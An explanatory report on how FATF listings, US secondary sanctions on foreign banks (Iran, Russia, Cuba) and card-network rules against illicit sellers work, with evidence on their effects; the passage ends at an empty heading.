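A new round of evaluations, which will take nearly six years, gives more weight to effectiveness. The first two reports came out in December 2025, and the plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, according to FATF (2026). Reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June.

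### The grey and black lists

A country with enough failing ratings automatically becomes a candidate for listing. If it doesn't improve enough in the time it is given, FATF puts it on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have made a high-level political commitment to fix their weaknesses and are working with FATF to do so. The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or won't cooperate. FATF asks other governments to impose closer checks on dealings with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting or ending those dealings. FATF updates both lists three times a year.

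The black list still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar after the update of 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only closer checks on Myanmar. It took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Going by FATF's June statement, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the places still on it include Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen and the British Virgin Islands. Vietnam could face harsher treatment. FATF will consider "next steps" if the country makes no tangible improvement by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

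Monaco's listing followed the usual course. Monaco isn't an FATF member, but FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026), and it had an action plan of reforms to complete. In June 2026 FATF gave the reforms a preliminary pass, but assessors still had to check them on site before FATF could close the plan (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). FATF removed Monaco from the list in October, 28 months after adding it. That was fairly quick, since listings between 2010 and 2020 lasted about four years on average.

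### How a listing is supposed to hurt

A grey listing doesn't prohibit any payments. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that it works because banks and investors treat the list as information about risk and pull back from the countries on it. Those countries' governments then change the law to get the money back.

Suppose FATF again put Turkey on the grey list while Corran was paying its tile factory. The New York correspondent bank's software gives each country a risk rating. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that banks typically update these ratings only when FATF publishes its decision, even if everyone expected it. After the update, payments that used to go through automatically stop for a manual check. Corran's $48,000 arrives a week late, after questions about the invoice, and the New York bank charges the Turkish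 bank more for the extra work. If the Turkish bank's business no longer covers the cost, the New York bank may close its account.

Turkish banks would then have a reason to lobby for stricter regulation of themselves, which banks rarely do. Morse found that banking associations often raise the alarm, sometimes before senior politicians have heard of FATF. In the Philippines, the remittance industry, which handles money migrants send home, was an important advocate of reform. Foreign banks' lending to the country had changed little when FATF first put it on the grey list, but dropped sharply once FATF threatened a harsher listing.

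### Listing and legislation

Morse tested the argument on laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010, so the timing fits the argument, but a worldwide trend with another cause would produce the same pattern.

She therefore compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law. After 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance of having one, while almost all listed countries had one. Yet in 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed.

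Morse also describes the result as listed countries being eight times more likely to adopt such a law. This is compatible with the rise from 25 percent to nearly 100 percent, which is only fourfold, if "eight times" refers to the chance of adoption in any given month. Multiplying a small monthly chance by eight would raise the five-year chance from 25 percent to about 90 percent.

This is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence of why. FATF lists countries because their laws are poor and then tells them what to fix, so a listed government has more to do and clearer instructions. It may also worry about embarrassment or its relations with Washington. The best support for the market explanation is Morse's finding that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

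### What a listing costs

If banks and investors do pull back, less money should flow into listed countries. The effect of listing is hard to measure because the task force may list a country when its economy is already in trouble, or when rising American interest rates are drawing money out of developing countries generally.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, dealt with this by selecting control variables from 2,842 candidates. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, to find the ones that predicted either capital inflows or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding those variables constant. Their data covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them grey-listed at some point, from 2000 to 2017.

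Inflows fell by an estimated average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time a country was listed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter. The estimate covers the quarter of the announcement and the three quarters on either side. With only one quarter on either side, the estimated fall was 4.8 percent. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual cases could greatly affect the results.

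Lagarda and Verastegui applied similar methods to 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, with data up to 2024. They found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. In a separate test for a sudden change at the moment of publication, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow came back, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed. These figures cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived through informal transfers or crypto.

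Other researchers doubt that there is a general effect. Morse (2019) estimated that listing cut cross-border bank inflows by about 15 percent, but missing data had kept her sample small, and only ten of the countries in it had been on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, cast doubt on the market explanation using a larger sample, with 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed. In that sample, the fall shrinks to about 2 percent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

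A small effect is also plausible because a big international bank may screen its customers against hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual companies, so it learns little from a list of countries. Still, failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. A more careful test of the same question gives a range from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, which easily includes Morse's 15 percent.

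Listing probably reduces the money coming into a country, but by less than the IMF paper's main figure and by amounts that vary widely between countries. An earlier study of Swift payment messages, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't consistently change. Even if the loss would be modest, a finance minister who believes that listing would be ruinous has reason enough to pass the law.

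### Laws on paper

Outsiders can easily check whether a country has passed a law, and FATF has been very successful at getting countries to pass the laws it calls for. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, notes that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's standard on criminalizing money laundering.

Enforcement looks much worse. Nershi cites field experiments in which researchers posed as customers to test whether firms screened them properly. Compliance was only 30 percent in the United States and 52 percent in the United Kingdom, both founding members of FATF. TD Bank's failures also happened in a country that already had the necessary laws. Nershi's own study of trading on crypto exchanges found that some countries enforced the same kind of rule much more strictly than others, and she concludes that current evaluations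 don't measure enforcement adequately.

FATF uses the separate effectiveness ratings to try to address this problem. Morse says that experts disagree about what makes a system effective, and that nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. FATF has started to pay more attention to the criminal assets that countries freeze and recover. These can be counted, but a large total might mean either good policing or a lot of crime.

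### Who ends up on the list

Rich countries find it easier to satisfy the assessors. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that a country's wealth and size were the main influences on its compliance. This is probably because so much of the cost is fixed. A small island state needs a supervisor and a financial intelligence unit just as France does, but it has far fewer taxpayers to pay for them.

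This adds to the complaint that FATF targets weak countries and spares the big financial centres. Monaco and the British Virgin Islands are financial centres that have been listed, but both are tiny. The United States no longer requires its companies to report their owners to the government, and it isn't on the list. Morse notes that Germany took longer to adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing than some listed countries did, and it wasn't listed either.

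One problem is that the lists are based on how weak a country's rules are, not on how much dirty money it handles. Morse gives the example of the American financial system, which is so large that even if only 1 percent of its money were criminal, the sum would be enormous. A country like Fiji might reasonably say that it has little financial crime and better uses for its officials, but it has to pass the same laws.

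FATF sometimes disciplines its own members. It threatened to expel Austria over a financial secrecy law, which Austria then dropped, and it used a similar threat against Turkey. To reduce the harm to poorer countries, FATF has urged banks to judge the risk of each relationship instead of cutting off whole countries, and in 2025 it revised its standards to encourage proportionate checks and financial inclusion. But banks decide which accounts to keep, and a bank that earns $200 from an account still has little reason to investigate before closing it.

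### Why a small group could set the rule

FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, relied more openly on coercion. Members could use countermeasures ranging from warnings to full economic sanctions. Nershi recounts that FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions and blacklisted 15 that June. The four largest offshore centres on the list (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) quickly met all of FATF's demands. Ten others made enough concessions to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru moved too slowly, and the United States imposed an embargo on it.

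Nershi attributes this success mainly to economic coercion by FATF's powerful members. She compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries to test whether blacklisting did lasting damage. In about a third of cases, it contributed to lower GDP per person over the following decade. Countries with large service sectors suffered most, and the poorest were almost unaffected, perhaps because they had less foreign banking business to lose.

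Both the old list and the new one depend on the same few financial centres. A government can reject FATF's standards, but its importers still need dollars, euros or pounds, and payments in those currencies generally pass through banks that American, European or British regulators can fine. The founding governments therefore only had to agree among themselves, regulate their own banks and publish a list that other countries would be afraid to be on, without needing the consent of 200 parliaments. If London or New York had stayed out, a listed country could have moved its business there.

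This kind of pressure works best on things a foreign assessor can verify, such as whether a statute exists. It has much less influence on how hard a country's police and supervisors try, and it has the least influence on the large financial centres, because no one can credibly threaten to cut them off.

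## Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

FATF publishes its lists and relies on banks to react to them. The United States can act more directly, by threatening to cut off a foreign bank's access to dollars if the bank serves someone under US sanctions. Since 2010 it has made this threat to banks that deal with Iran, and since December 2023 to banks that deal with Russia's military suppliers. In May 2026 it extended the threat to banks that deal with Cuba.

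### Payments with and without an American link

Primary sanctions bind people and companies within a government's jurisdiction. Corran and the New York correspondent bank have to follow the American sanctions list because both are in the United States. The tile factory's bank is in Turkey, so it may serve a customer on that list as long as Turkish law allows it.

American law applies to the Turkish bank when it uses dollars. A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually goes through correspondent accounts in New York, so a foreign bank that sends a forbidden payment that way causes an American bank to break the law. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* states that foreigners may not cause such a violation, even if the American bank doesn't know about it. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving dollars through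 the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The charge was that it had broken primary sanctions by using American banks, though people often describe the case as a secondary sanction. Prosecutors would have had no such case if the bank had made the same payments in euros without involving anyone in the United States.

Secondary sanctions target that euro payment. They penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, "even where no U.S. nexus exists", as Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* puts it. The U.S. government can't tell a foreign bank what to do in its own country and currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank, as Kenyon's *Secondary Sanctions* explains.

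To penalize a foreign bank, OFAC can impose strict conditions on its correspondent accounts in the United States or ban it from having any. OFAC can also put the bank on its main sanctions list, which freezes the bank's American property and stops nearly all its dealings with Americans. Separately, section 311 of the PATRIOT Act lets FinCEN declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and order American banks to close its accounts. Another foreign bank that keeps dealing with a listed one may be penalized too.

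### What the foreign bank stands to lose

Suppose the Turkish bank also serves an electronics trader who sells components to a Russian company on the American list. The Russian company pays in lira from a bank in Moscow, and no American firm takes part. This kind of business earns the Turkish bank $1 million a year.

The bank's dollar account in New York is worth far more. The bank uses it to collect Corran's $48,000 and the export earnings of its other customers, and to pay for goods they import in dollars. If it lost the account, those customers would take their deposits and loans to a competitor. Say the bank puts the whole loss at $1 billion. By the same refusal rule that applies to fines, it should give up the Russian business if the yearly chance of losing the account is more than $1 million divided by $1 billion, or one in 1,000. (The figures are illustrations.)

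With a threshold that low, a few designations can deter many banks. If 500 banks are in this position and the Treasury penalises one at random each year, each faces a risk of one in 500. That is twice the threshold, so they should all leave. If ten banks stay, the risk for each of them rises to one in ten. If every bank leaves, the Treasury has nobody to penalise. An absence of designations may therefore mean either that the threat has deterred every bank or that the Treasury doesn't intend to carry it out.

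Companies other than banks respond in the same way. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, a Kyiv School of Economics paper by Hilgenstock, gives the example of Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. In December 2019 Congress made sanctions mandatory for anyone providing ships to lay the pipes, and Allseas, the Swiss-based company laying them, stopped almost immediately.

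The threat is much weaker against a small bank that hardly uses dollars. Losing its account might cost it only $5 million, and as larger banks withdraw, Russian traders will pay it higher fees. If it can earn $3 million a year from them, it should keep serving them unless it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 60 percent. A few banks like this could keep much of the trade going, though at a higher price.

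A giant Chinese bank would lose an enormous amount if Washington cut it off from the U.S. financial system. But doing so would also disrupt American trade and financial markets, so the bank may reasonably doubt that Washington would do it.

### Iran and the European response

The 2010 law on Iran let the Treasury restrict or close the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions for the Revolutionary Guard or for blacklisted Iranian banks. In July 2012 the Treasury used this power against Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, neither of which was a major international bank.

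Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including secondary ones. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and brought the sanctions back. The European Union stayed in the deal, and at that point nobody had found Iran in violation. European companies left Iran anyway, Hilgenstock writes, because they couldn't risk losing access to the dollar.

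European law was supposed to prevent this. In 1996 the EU adopted a "blocking statute" against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and in 2018 it extended the statute to the Iran sanctions that the United States had restored. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it names and makes foreign judgments based on those laws unenforceable in the EU. It also lets companies sue for damages and requires them to tell the European Commission when the sanctions affect their interests.

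Hilgenstock judged that the statute didn't reduce the effect of the American threat. A European bank risked a penalty at home if it dropped an Iranian client, but it risked its dollar business if it kept the client. A bank that dropped the client could also say it had left Iran for commercial reasons, which might be true and would be hard to disprove.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom then tried to remove the need for dollars. In January 2019 they set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a company meant to clear lawful trade with Iran. A European firm that bought Iranian goods could pay a European firm that sold medicine to Iran, and Iranian buyers could pay Iranian sellers in the same way, so no money had to cross the border. According to *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, INSTEX completed its first transaction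 only in March 2020. It handled a few more and wound down in 2023.

INSTEX offered a way to pay without dollars, but it did not remove the threat of US sanctions. The medicine company and its bank still had dollar business elsewhere, and the United States could punish them for the Iranian sale whatever currency they used.

### The order on Russia's suppliers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned the export of many technologies to it. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) tracks sales to Russia of the banned machinery and electronics. The sanctioning countries in its data sold Russia $2.4 billion of these goods a month in 2021 and $0.3 billion a month in 2023. Over the same period, sales by countries outside the coalition grew from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion a month, which replaced some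 of the lost trade but left the total 27 percent lower.

Western governments had little direct power over the new suppliers, but those suppliers still had to get paid, and their banks often needed dollars for other business. On 22 December 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14114, which allowed OFAC to penalise foreign banks for significant transactions connected with Russia's military industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* notes that the order matters to banks even if their Russian business is outside American jurisdiction.

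The order was also unusually strict. A bank could face penalties whether it handled a transaction "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). Since careful checks didn't guarantee that a bank would avoid penalties, banks had a strong reason to refuse all Russian payments, including those for ordinary consumer goods.

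Many banks did. *US claims sanctions success* (bne IntelliNews, 2024) reported that two months after the order, the deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, cited declines in the money moving between Russia and Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. He relied partly on reports from banks and had an obvious interest in announcing a success, but other evidence is consistent with his account. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, people involved in the trade described trouble with Turkish payments for Russian oil, which the order didn't explicitly target.

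BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cited media reports that many Chinese banks, including the giant ICBC, had stopped accepting even yuan payments from Russian firms that spring. Small banks with no other international business gained market share. This is roughly what a bank's calculation predicts, except that ICBC evidently took the threat more seriously than its size might suggest. The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin’s Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024) includes an anonymous Russian businessman's estimate that banks were returning about 80 percent of payments to China, but nobody has confirmed it.

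### Russian trade in 2024

Exports to Russia also fell. China's were nearly 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, the first such fall since the start of the war, according to Chinese customs figures reported by The Moscow Times. Turkey's fell by 28.3 percent in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, according to Turkish official statistics quoted in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*.

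Russia's total imports fell much less. According to central bank figures cited by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński in *Russia’s weak spot*, imports in the first eight months of 2024 were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, and exports were just over 1 percent lower. They believe the financial sanctions were working, but call the fall in trade relatively modest.

All these figures compare one year with the one before, so they include the effects of everything else that changed. The analysis site Re:Russia (2024) observes that imports largely followed the value of the rouble and began to recover in mid-2024, but it still considers payment difficulties another key cause of the decline. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) supports that view, since imports weakened even though Russian demand was strong and the rouble had risen in real terms.

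Russia had a current account surplus of $53 billion in 2024, slightly more than in 2023, according to BOFIT (2025). The surplus is weak evidence of whether the order worked, because a country that can't pay for imports may also run a larger surplus. BOFIT does mention that sanctions were delaying the return of Russia's export earnings.

The order very probably made large banks refuse Russian payments and probably reduced imports for some months. There is less evidence that it permanently reduced the supply of military goods. Hilgenstock considers the order among the most effective measures of the war. He also says that the United States took no enforcement action under it in almost two years, and that the goods kept arriving, though probably at a much higher price.

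CSIS is more doubtful about secondary sanctions against Russia's suppliers in general. Turkish exports of sensitive goods fell in 2023 and 2024, but exports from India, and later from other countries, rose. Total flows through these intermediaries fell, but the timing only loosely matched particular sanctions. China and Hong Kong supplied most of what the coalition no longer sold, so Russia's total imports of these goods had largely recovered within a year of the invasion, although the goods were of lower quality and cost more.

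Sanctions on oil tankers offer a somewhat cleaner test of the secondary threat. By late October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, the United Kingdom 519 and the United States 215, with only 152 on all three lists. Hilgenstock cites evidence that an American listing hurt a ship's business more than a European or British one. Only the American listing implies that ports, insurers and refineries could be punished for dealing with the ship. The difference is what one would expect if that threat matters, though the United States may have picked tankers that were easier to put out of business.

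### How much trade depends on banks

Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, the most detailed study of banks and Russian trade, estimates how much trade a company loses when its bank can no longer serve it properly. It examines the removal of Russian banks from Swift and the departure of Western banks from Russia. Its data end in December 2023, the month of the executive order, so it provides no direct evidence on secondary sanctions.

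The study uses Russian customs records of individual transactions from 2016 to 2023. The records for 2016 and 2017 also name the bank that handled each transaction. Nearly 90 percent of importers used a single bank for their trade with a given country, and more than 90 percent kept the same main bank from one year to the next. In 2016 Western banks handled almost 47 percent of all import transactions, and Citibank handled more than any Russian bank.

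Jiao and Wei matched each company to its main bank as of 2017 and followed its trade from January 2020. They compared companies whose banks had lost access to Swift with companies that traded the same product with the same country in the same month but used other banks. Both groups faced the same export bans and the same demand for the product, so any difference in their trade should be due to their banks.

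The EU removed seven Russian banks from Swift in March 2022 and three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest, that June. As a result, companies that banked with the first seven imported 24.2 percent less from the EU, the United States and other Western countries, and exported 18.9 percent less to them. For customers of the other three banks, imports from the West fell by 36.7 percent and exports by 17.3 percent. The departure of Western banks had a larger effect, cutting their customers' imports from the West by 48.8 percent and exports by 22.5 percent.

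Most of this loss came from companies that stopped trading rather than traded less. The first removal reduced the number of importing companies by 4.5 percent and the second by 13.3 percent.

After the first removal, imports from China fell by only 4.6 percent, while those from the EU fell by 24 percent and those from the United States by 53.1 percent. After the second, imports from China rose by about 9 percent. But companies that had relied on departing Western banks also imported about a third less from China, so these banks had evidently been handling a good deal of trade that did not involve Western countries.

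Companies could avoid some of the damage by using other currencies, particularly the Chinese renminbi (the yuan). A Russian importer that pays a Chinese supplier in renminbi through a Chinese bank does not need Citibank or a dollar account. Jiao and Wei found that this kind of settlement weakened the effect of the financial sanctions on trade with non-Western countries. They found no significant role for barter.

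The percentages cover only companies that used the affected banks, which handled just part of Russia's trade. In total, the financial sanctions reduced Russia's imports from the EU by an estimated $34.9 billion a year, or 18.5 percent of trade in 2021. Imports from China fell by an estimated $6.1 billion, or 9.2 percent, while imports from Turkey rose slightly.

Even these totals could be too high. If a company at Sberbank lost an order to a competitor at another bank, the comparison would count a loss even though Russia still got the goods. The estimate for departing Western banks has another weakness, because many of Citibank's customers in Russia were probably subsidiaries of Western companies that were leaving anyway. But imports fell by about 42 percent for customers of Western banks that shrank in Russia and by only 11 percent for customers of those that expanded, which suggests that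 the banks caused some of the decline.

Chinese settlement was therefore the main gap in the financial sanctions just before Executive Order 14114 threatened the banks that provided it. Banks' refusal of yuan payments in the spring of 2024 suggests that the threat of secondary sanctions can restrict, at least for a while, a payment route that removal from Swift leaves open.

### Should banks enforce export controls?

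Supporters of using banks this way want governments to make it routine. In *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Vlasyuk (2024) argues that smuggling banned technology involves the same long chains, poor documents and opaque companies as money laundering. Banks have two decades of practice in dealing with these problems. She proposes that banks monitor trade in controlled goods and block illicit payments, and that manufacturers adopt similar checks, with investigations and fines to make both take the work seriously.

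However, banks don't see the goods. An invoice for "electronic parts" could cover parts for a washing machine or a missile, and a bank officer in Istanbul would struggle to tell which. Manufacturers know their products much better, so Vlasyuk's second proposal may be the stronger one. Banks are better at noticing when a trading company that opened last month is already sending millions of dollars' worth of goods to one buyer.

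Hilgenstock wants the EU to develop its own power over foreign companies, since it may not always be able to count on the United States. The coalition against Russia produces about 60 percent of the world's output but has only about 15 percent of its people, and the ten largest emerging economies apart from Russia haven't joined. The EU moved in this direction in July 2025, when it gained the power to ban dealings with foreign banks that seriously undermine its Russia sanctions. But it still maintains that secondary sanctions violate international law, and foreign governments will almost certainly notice the contradiction.

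One objection to secondary sanctions is that they make a bank in Turkey or India enforce a policy that its government never adopted and its customers had no chance to oppose. The bank's government may come to see reliance on the dollar as a threat to its independence and help build an alternative. CSIS warns that overusing these sanctions may use up American leverage. China's interbank payment system now processes more than $100 billion a day, and those running mBridge, a China-led blockchain payment project, are considering operating it commercially.

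These systems have grown for several reasons, so their size doesn't show how much business sanctions have driven to them. They also give little protection to a bank that still needs dollars for other customers, as INSTEX and the refused yuan payments both showed. But a bank with no dollar business can use them freely, so the more likely danger for Washington, at least in the near term, is a separate group of such banks that specialise in sanctioned trade.

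Russia has tried to build specialised channels of this kind. In October 2026 the United States blacklisted A7, a Russian payment platform, over alleged sanctions evasion (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Blacklists Russia’s A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion*, 2026). The EU is preparing its 22nd package of sanctions on Russia, according to Kenyon's *More Russia Sanctions Coming* (2026).

### Cuba

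On 1 May 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14404, which applies the legal design of the Russia sanctions to Cuba. A foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for a blocked person likewise risks losing its access to dollars. The United States has since listed 55 people and organisations under the order, including GAESA, the military conglomerate thought to control most of the Cuban economy.

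Many of the foreigners at risk this time are from countries allied with the United States. CSIS calculates that eurozone countries sold Cuba an average of $463 million in sensitive goods a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with $290 million from China. Fewer than 1 percent of the people and organisations on America's Cuba lists also appear on European or British ones. The new listings already include a nickel and cobalt venture with a Canadian partner.

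The EU wrote its blocking statute with Cuba in mind. If it adds the new American order to the statute's annex, a European bank could break European law by obeying the order. CSIS still expects most companies to decide that their Cuban business is too small to be worth the risk. It suggests that the US start with targets inside Cuba and consult the EU and the UK before acting against European firms.

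### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States is again threatening sanctions over Iran, and the new threats are much broader. In April 2026, with the two countries at war, the Treasury warned foreign banks that it was ready to use secondary sanctions (Washington Examiner, *Treasury threatens foreign banks aiding Iran with ‘Economic Fury’ sanctions*, 2026). On 24 August it launched "Operation Economic Outcast", a campaign to cut Iran's remaining financial ties. Foreigners now risk sanctions for working in Iran's digital asset, technology, gold, aviation and shipping sectors, as well as in finance and oil.

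Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), written a week after the campaign's launch, found that the new sanctions were limited compared with the rhetoric and that the campaign relied mainly on diplomatic pressure and the threat of further sanctions. American officials were giving other countries deadlines to close particular operations, such as branches of Iran's Bank Melli. The Treasury also suspended licences that had let Iranians abroad send money to relatives, a step that affects people well beyond the government and the Revolutionary Guard.

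The first target was the five branches in the United Arab Emirates of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. On 28 August FinCEN proposed cutting them off from American correspondent accounts, saying that more than 100 possible Iranian front companies had moved about $1.8 billion through them between January 2024 and June 2026. American banks would also have to take reasonable steps to stop the branches from getting dollars through other foreign banks. Because the proposal covers only these branches, the rest of Banque Misr can keep doing business in dollars, which gives the bank a strong reason to prevent such transfers.

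OFAC has put a small Turkish bank, Golden Global, on its main sanctions list. The U.S. Treasury accuses it of handling tens of millions of dollars for the Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations arm and of offering correspondent services to Iranian banks. If Corran's tile factory had its account there, the New York bank would have to freeze the $48,000, even though neither Ana nor the factory had done anything wrong. Treasury guidance from October warns companies about this risk, which can come from a bank they never chose, deep in the payment chain, according to PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026).

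On 14 September the Treasury listed VTB, one of Russia's biggest banks, for helping Iran evade sanctions (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Russia's VTB Bank latest target in Treasury's economic campaign against Iran*). VTB had already lost access to the dollar because of the war in Ukraine, so the listing could do little more to it directly. The listing matters more to VTB's foreign partners, which could now face penalties themselves (The Jerusalem Post, *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals*).

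China is the hardest case, because it buys Iranian oil and its banks would be very costly to cut off. The Irish Times' *Iran vows to retaliate after US widens sanctions* (2026) noted that the Treasury threatened Iran's trading partners when it launched the campaign but did not mention China. American sanctions experts interviewed in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign could be effective only if Washington carried out its threats. Penalties on a small Turkish bank, five branches of an Egyptian bank and a Russian bank already cut off from the dollar don't yet show whether Washington would penalize a major Chinese bank.

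## Cutting off sellers' card payments

Visa and Mastercard can discipline any acquiring bank (a bank that handles card sales for sellers), because each has agreed to follow their rules. This includes giant Chinese banks that Washington may hesitate to cut off. The card networks use this power against sellers of fake medicines, pirated software and other forbidden goods. The acquiring bank closes the seller's account, and he can no longer take cards. Nobody has to find him or persuade the police in his country to act.

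Researchers have measured the effects of this unusually well, because they could buy things from the sellers and see which bank took the money.

### The networks' rules for sellers

Corran's acquiring bank must check that Corran is a genuine business before signing a contract with it, and must then monitor its sales. If Corran breaks a network rule, the bank must promptly make Corran stop, and Mastercard can fine the bank (Mastercard, 2026).

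The bank also gives Corran a merchant category code, a number for its main line of trade that goes out with every payment request. The buyer's bank can decline every payment with a gambling code, for example, without knowing anything else about the seller. Payments to a casino with a tile shop's code would get through, so the networks penalise banks that assign false codes.

Card networks can identify some bad sellers by their chargebacks, which are refunds that a buyer's bank forces after a dispute. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), a bank can face penalties if one of its sellers has too many. But a customer who knowingly bought a fake watch and likes it won't dispute the charge. The networks need complaints from others to find such sales, and Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* mentions reports from police, advocacy groups and owners of intellectual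 property.

A website doesn't show which bank processes the seller's card payments (the acquiring bank), so an investigator usually has to make a test purchase. The investigator uses a card whose issuing bank will share its records, and the payment record identifies the acquiring bank and the seller's account there.

The possible penalties are large compared with what a bank earns from a small shop. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that Visa charges up to $400,000 for breaking its rules on high-risk trades. If a bank keeps 1 percent of a shop's $500,000 in yearly card sales, it earns $5,000 a year, so a $400,000 charge would equal 80 years of earnings from that shop.

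Mastercard runs a shared list of terminated sellers, called MATCH and recently renamed MATCH Pro, to stop shops dropped by one bank from turning to another. A bank that drops a seller under Mastercard's programme for fraudulent sellers must add it to the list within five days, and the seller stays there for five years. According to The Green Sheet, the usual way to get off the list is to show that the bank listed the seller by mistake, unless the problem was a data security failure that the seller has since fixed. The fraud programme gives the bank 15 days to contest Mastercard's preliminary finding, but the seller has no similar right. A lawful shop therefore depends on its bank to argue for it, and the bank may decide that $5,000 a year doesn't justify the effort.

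Enforcement is also getting faster. Since July 2026, acquiring banks have had to start investigating a suspected scam seller within 72 hours, according to *Mastercard’s New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026* by the payment company Corepay.

### Three banks behind the spam

In 2010 most spammers were freelance advertisers who worked on commission for "affiliate programs", which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. A program needed web addresses, servers, suppliers and a bank. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which of these would be hardest to replace.

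The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and visited sites that accounted for 98 percent of them. They traced the shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software to 45 affiliate programs. Then they tried to buy something from each major program, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer authorised 76 of the 120 attempts, 56 went through to final payment, and 49 orders arrived.

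The 76 authorised purchases led to 13 acquiring banks. Three of them served the shops advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam, and one, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, served those advertised in more than 60 percent. These percentages measure spam volume, not sales, so a program that advertised little but sold a lot would barely affect them. They also assume that all of a program's shops used the same bank, though the test purchases found only two exceptions.

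The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace, as well as few in number. A single registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the web addresses, but a spammer could buy a new one for under a dollar from any of about 900 registrars. A new server cost as little as $30 a month. Opening a card account took days or weeks, and Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days. When the researchers kept buying for another four months, they found that many programs had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. This was the favourable case in the earlier calculation of how many firms have to refuse, where there were three sellers instead of fifty.

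Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the acquiring banks quickly enough, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were. They suggested that American card issuers refuse online payments with certain category codes to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases could update the blacklist faster than a program could find a new bank. But an honest pharmacy in Baku that used a blacklisted bank would lose its American customers too.

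### What happened when brand owners complained

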